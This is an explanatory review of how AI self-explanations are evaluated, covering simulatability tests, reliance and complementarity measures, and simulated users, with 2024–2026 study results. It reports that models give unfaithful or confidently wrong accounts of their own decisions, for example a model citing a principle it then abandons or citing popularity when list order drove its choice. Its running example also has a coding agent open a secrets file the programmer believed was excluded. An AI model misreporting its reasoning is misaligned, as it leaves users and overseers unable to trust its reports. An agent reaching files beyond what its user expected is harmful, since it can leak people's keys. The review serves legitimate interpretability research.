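Prediction tests measure simulatability, or how well someone can predict a system's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict what the system would do if the input were different.

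Asking the programmer whether the agent will open secrets.json is a forward test. In a counterfactual test, the programmer would see a session in which the agent opened the file, along with its explanation, and say whether the agent would still have opened it if the request hadn't mentioned a key.

People can make some predictions without any explanation, so researchers compare accuracy with and without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

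$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Explanation A raised the clerk's accuracy from 60% to 85%. This is 25 of a possible 40 points, so the normalised gain is 62.5%. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. The researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five language models then predicted each model's decision on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

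Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was explaining itself. The normalised gains were 11.0% to 36.5%. But for 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

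The predictors in that study were all language models, but in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people took a similar test. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, over 700 predictions in each condition. A difference this small could easily be due to chance or to a second look at the question. People's average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

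Participants' comments suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible American pupils, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the mail carrier explanation as persuasive but say it doesn't determine the model's next answer.

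### Outputs that are hard to score

Predictions are easy to score when there are only two possible answers, but harder when an agent playing a game may have dozens of possible moves, because almost nobody will guess the exact one. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), 86 people predicted an agent's move on a board of 36 squares. A random guess would be right less than 3% of the time. If a good explanation raised accuracy to 6%, a small study would probably miss the improvement.

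They therefore give partial credit based on how the agent rates its options. Suppose it rates its chosen square at 0.90, another at 0.88 and a third at 0.10. Someone who predicts the second square has understood the agent better than someone who predicts the third, although both predictions are wrong.

Free text needs a different method, since nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) break an explanation into separate claims and check how many hold for a new input. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations, its summary of another article should include that article's key event and any quotations.

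An explanation's *precision* is the share of such expectations that the new output meets. Its *generality* is the variety of new inputs it applies to. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice, and the medical explanations were also less general. For example, an explanation of advice about a runny nose that has lasted three months applies to few other patients.

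Human annotators could see the new output when they checked these claims, so the study measured whether GPT-4 Turbo behaved as its explanations implied. It did not measure whether people would have predicted that behavior.

### Why the 2026 results differ

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation in the paper that describes the two kinds of simulation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) examined explanations of unexpected behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) questioned the use of language models as predictors.

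| Study | Who made the predictions | What they predicted | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | 28 people and two language models | Answers to altered yes/no questions | People: +2 points. Language models: about +15 and +31 |
| Mayne and colleagues, February | Five language models | Decisions on similar cases | +4 to +11 points |
| Hong and Roth, June | One language model, with a second as a check | Answers to another question about the same passage | −1 to +24 points, depending on the kind of explanation |
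| Karvonen and colleagues, August | Five language models | Whether editing a prompt would change an unexpected behaviour | No gain before training; afterwards, weak predictors improved and strong ones got worse |
| Poché and colleagues, September | Four language models | Labels chosen by a text classifier | Small gains for three predictors, but not the fourth |

Only the January study had people make predictions, and it found the smallest gain for them. The comparison with language models is imperfect because the people saw only GPT-4's explanations, for 50 original questions. But even on the same items, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

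The February and August results differ partly because the behaviour was different. The February decisions depended on a short list of details about a patient, employee or customer, so an explanation that correctly names the important detail will often apply to the next case.

Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for surprising responses, mostly to prompts from real users, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the language model Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list and always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end,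 the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

Predictors did no better with a model's own explanation of such behaviour than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on explanations backed by these experiments. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations still helped weak predictors, which had done badly with the transcript alone, but misled strong predictors, which had already done well.

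Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 working from the transcript. But someone has to think of the edit first, whereas an explanation could point out a cause nobody had considered.

### Learning about the system or about the task

A predictor can make better predictions without having learned about the system. In the June study, three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

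| What GPT-5-mini saw | Change in exact matches, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The single most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |

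Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but much of its benefit came from the information it gave about the passage. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. If one model's reasoning shows that a passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", a predictor can guess that another model won't give the office's founding date.

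Mayne and colleagues' February study supports the same conclusion. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remainder is some evidence that a model can report facts about itself that an outsider can't. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained one model to predict another.

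Poché and colleagues found that language models can often predict a classifier's labels without being given an explanation. They tested the models on texts such as short biographies. The classifier had labelled half of these texts wrongly, so a model that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet models given only a task description and the names of the labels scored over 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least two fifths of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations made little difference to the scores.

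Replacing the names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The best-scoring explanations simply associated Class_0 with "surgeon", which reveals the hidden label without explaining how the classifier works.

The gain in the February study excludes what the predictors knew without an explanation, so Poché and colleagues' results don't overturn it. But those results do mean that a small gain may come from a predictor ignoring a good explanation, and that a large gain may come from information about the task.

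### Relying on the system

Someone who can predict a system must still decide when to follow it. Over-reliance usually means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can measure both by recording a person's answer before and after showing them the advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions can lead to contradictory conclusions. Without an explanation, the clerk makes 24 mistakes, 14 by accepting wrong advice and 10 by rejecting right advice, which looks mainly like over-reliance. But the clerk would have made only 20 mistakes by accepting all the advice, which suggests under-reliance.

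The usual definitions also judge decisions with hindsight. Accepting advice that has a 95% chance of being right is sensible if the clerk's own answer is less certain, but it counts as over-reliance whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead define the level of reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{person's own answer}]$$

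Researchers compare how much a person relies on an AI with the level of reliance that would produce the best results. A person over-relies if they rely on it more than that and under-relies if they rely on it less.

### Doing better together

Complementarity is a stricter standard than improvement. A clerk who goes from 70 right answers to 76 with an AI's help has improved, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone, which gets 80.

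*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, and made it worse when the AI alone was better.

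A newer synthesis reaches a similar conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents find studies, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears, with minimal human involvement. Its October 2026 estimate of the shortfall was 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the two estimates don't establish that the shortfall is growing. It could grow as AI improves if people keep overriding systems that are better than they are.

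These averages cover many tasks and kinds of AI, and a shortfall doesn't mean that a given explanation failed. To test an explanation, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare its results with those of people who use the same AI without the explanation. In the invoice example, explanation A doesn't improve the results, while explanation B adds eight right answers.

### The best use of the same information

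A human-AI pair can also fail because there was little to gain from combining the two. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. This decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and knows how often the human and the AI are each right in cases of that kind.

Suppose the clerk and the AI initially agree on 70 invoices and are right about 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30. Of these, 18 are in the local currency, and the AI is right about 17 of them. The other 12 are in foreign currencies, and the clerk is right about 9 of them.

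| Who decides | How they settle the 30 disagreements | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker who can't look at individual cases | Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker | Follows the AI on local invoices and the clerk on foreign ones | 86 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 24 times | Follows the AI on all local invoices and half the foreign ones | 83 |
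| Clerk with explanation A | Follows the AI 24 times | 76 |

The first row is the *rational baseline*, which a human-AI pair must beat to achieve complementarity. The second is the *rational benchmark*. However good the explanation is, combining the human and the AI can add at most six right answers here.

The third row separates two reasons why the clerk with explanation A falls ten answers short. Three of the ten come from following the AI too often, 24 times instead of the ideal 18. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*. The other seven come from following it on the wrong invoices, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide both losses by the six answers available from combining the clerk and the AI, to compare different experiments.

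Without an explanation, the clerk under-relies on the AI, following it only 14 times. With explanation A, the clerk over-relies on it instead, and the score stays at 76. With explanation B, the clerk follows the AI 20 times, which is still slightly too many, but mostly on the right invoices.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding the people's judgments to the AI's, so the experiment was unlikely to show complementarity, whatever explanations it tested.

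Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations had made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied on the AI too much, but this lowered their performance only a little. Their performance suffered mostly because they accepted its answers on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore not have helped much, and Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people recognise where it is likely to fail.

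The ideal decision-maker is hard to simulate when every case is different. If researchers treat each case as unique, the simulation in effect learns every answer and the benchmark is too high. If they group similar cases, the benchmark may be too low. Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark both ways.

The benchmark also assumes that the final decision is either the person's original answer or the AI's. A person and an AI could do better than this ideal if their conversation led them to a third answer that neither would have reached alone.

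### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Asking people whether they liked or trusted an explanation is easier than running any of these tests. But ratings can rise even when understanding doesn't improve much, as confidence did in Hong and Roth's January study. Explanation Navigator, by contrast, improved people's understanding without significantly raising their own ratings of it.

A high trust rating is especially hard to interpret, because more trust helps people who have been rejecting good advice but can harm those who have been accepting bad advice. Ratings do matter in tests of whether people will use an explanation at all, since even a helpful explanation is useless if everyone closes it.

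Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, propose checking whether people do anything with an explanation. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and identified 60 actions that relied on 12 categories of information. Some actions are easy to observe, such as calling a pharmacist. Others are changes of mind, and one doctor could think of no action except trusting the application more. Designers can use the list to state in advance what they expect an explanation to make people do, but they would still have to check that the action was the right one.

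### When the person helps to shape the explanation

In a standard experiment, everyone in a group sees the same explanation. This isn't possible when a chatbot explains itself in conversation, because its explanation depends on what each person asks. Kim and colleagues, who proposed agentic interpretability, call this situation "human-entangled-in-the-loop".

Suppose some users learn from a conversation that a coding agent can open listed files, and later protect their keys better than other users. The explanation may have helped them, or they may have received it only because they already knew enough to ask about file access and might have protected their keys anyway.

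Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots instead of different explanations, as in the Explanation Navigator experiment and the one on preparing for medical appointments. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the comparison measures the average effect of a whole method of explaining and can't easily isolate the sentence or question that made the difference. Results may also be hard to reproduce, since both people and language models vary from one conversation to the next.

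A researcher could also show each finished conversation to a second person who took no part in it. If the second person predicts the agent as well as the first did, the content of the explanation was probably enough. If they do worse, taking part may have mattered, or the explanation may have suited only the person it was written for.

Kim and colleagues also recommend measuring what people can do afterwards, such as whether programmers debug a model faster or a chess player's rating improves. They acknowledge that such measures are open to objection when the goal is to improve the AI system, because the system might have improved just as much without anyone understanding it better.

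### Simulated users

Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, because human studies are slow and expensive. Researchers can run the same conversation with a simulated user hundreds of times, changing one thing each time.

The 2026 studies give several reasons not to treat results from simulated users as predictions about people. In the January study, language models gained far more from explanations than people did. In the August study, weak and strong simulated readers produced opposite results for the same explanations. A researcher would need to know which simulated readers resemble the intended users, and perhaps none do. Simulated patients in the experiment by Bean and colleagues had also done better than real patients and varied less.

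Explicitly telling the language models to simulate the classifier doesn't reliably fix this. When Poché and colleagues tried it, accuracy generally fell. They recommend testing more of the classifier's mistakes, using several language models, and including a deliberately useless explanation that reveals the hidden labels. If that explanation scores highest, the test isn't measuring how useful explanations are.

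Language models are more convincing as substitutes for annotators, because checking whether a summary contains a quotation is much easier to imitate than being confused by an explanation. In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo checked whether claims appeared in a text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with human annotators at 0.48 to 0.71 for news summaries and 0.54 to 0.74 for medical advice. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.71 for news summaries and 0.73 to 0.76 for medical advice.

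They are also suitable for finding out whether an explanation contains any useful information, which Mayne and colleagues wanted to know. If several capable models learn nothing from the explanation, developers have a reason to revise it before recruiting people. If the models do learn something, only a study with human participants can establish whether people would learn it too.

### Which tests reach the interaction

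Prediction tests measure how well the person knows the system, that is, how closely $M_h^R$ matches $M^R$. In all five 2026 studies, the predictors had to say what an AI system would do, not what a person and an AI system would do together. The studies also told them which case to consider, whereas the programmer would have had to realise that file access was worth considering.

Reliance tests measure what a person does, but usually only one decision about one piece of advice. The programmer would pass such a test, because the program they accepted from the agent was correct. The pair would also do well on a test of joint performance that checked only whether the program worked. Neither test would detect the leak unless the researchers had decided beforehand to count it.

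An explanation of an interaction includes claims about both parties, so a direct test has to change both. For the leak, those claims are about the agent's file access and the programmer's belief about that access. Researchers could give programmers a project containing a dummy key and randomly assign them to four groups.

| | Programmer not told what .gitignore does | Programmer told that it doesn't block the agent |
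|---|---|---|
| **Agent can open listed files** | The key should often leak | The key should leak less often |
| **Software blocks listed files** | The key should not leak through the agent's file reading | The key should not leak through the agent's file reading |

If telling programmers makes no difference in the top row, either the explanation is wrong about how much the belief matters or the programmers did not believe what they were told. Asking them afterwards which files the agent could open would help distinguish these possibilities.
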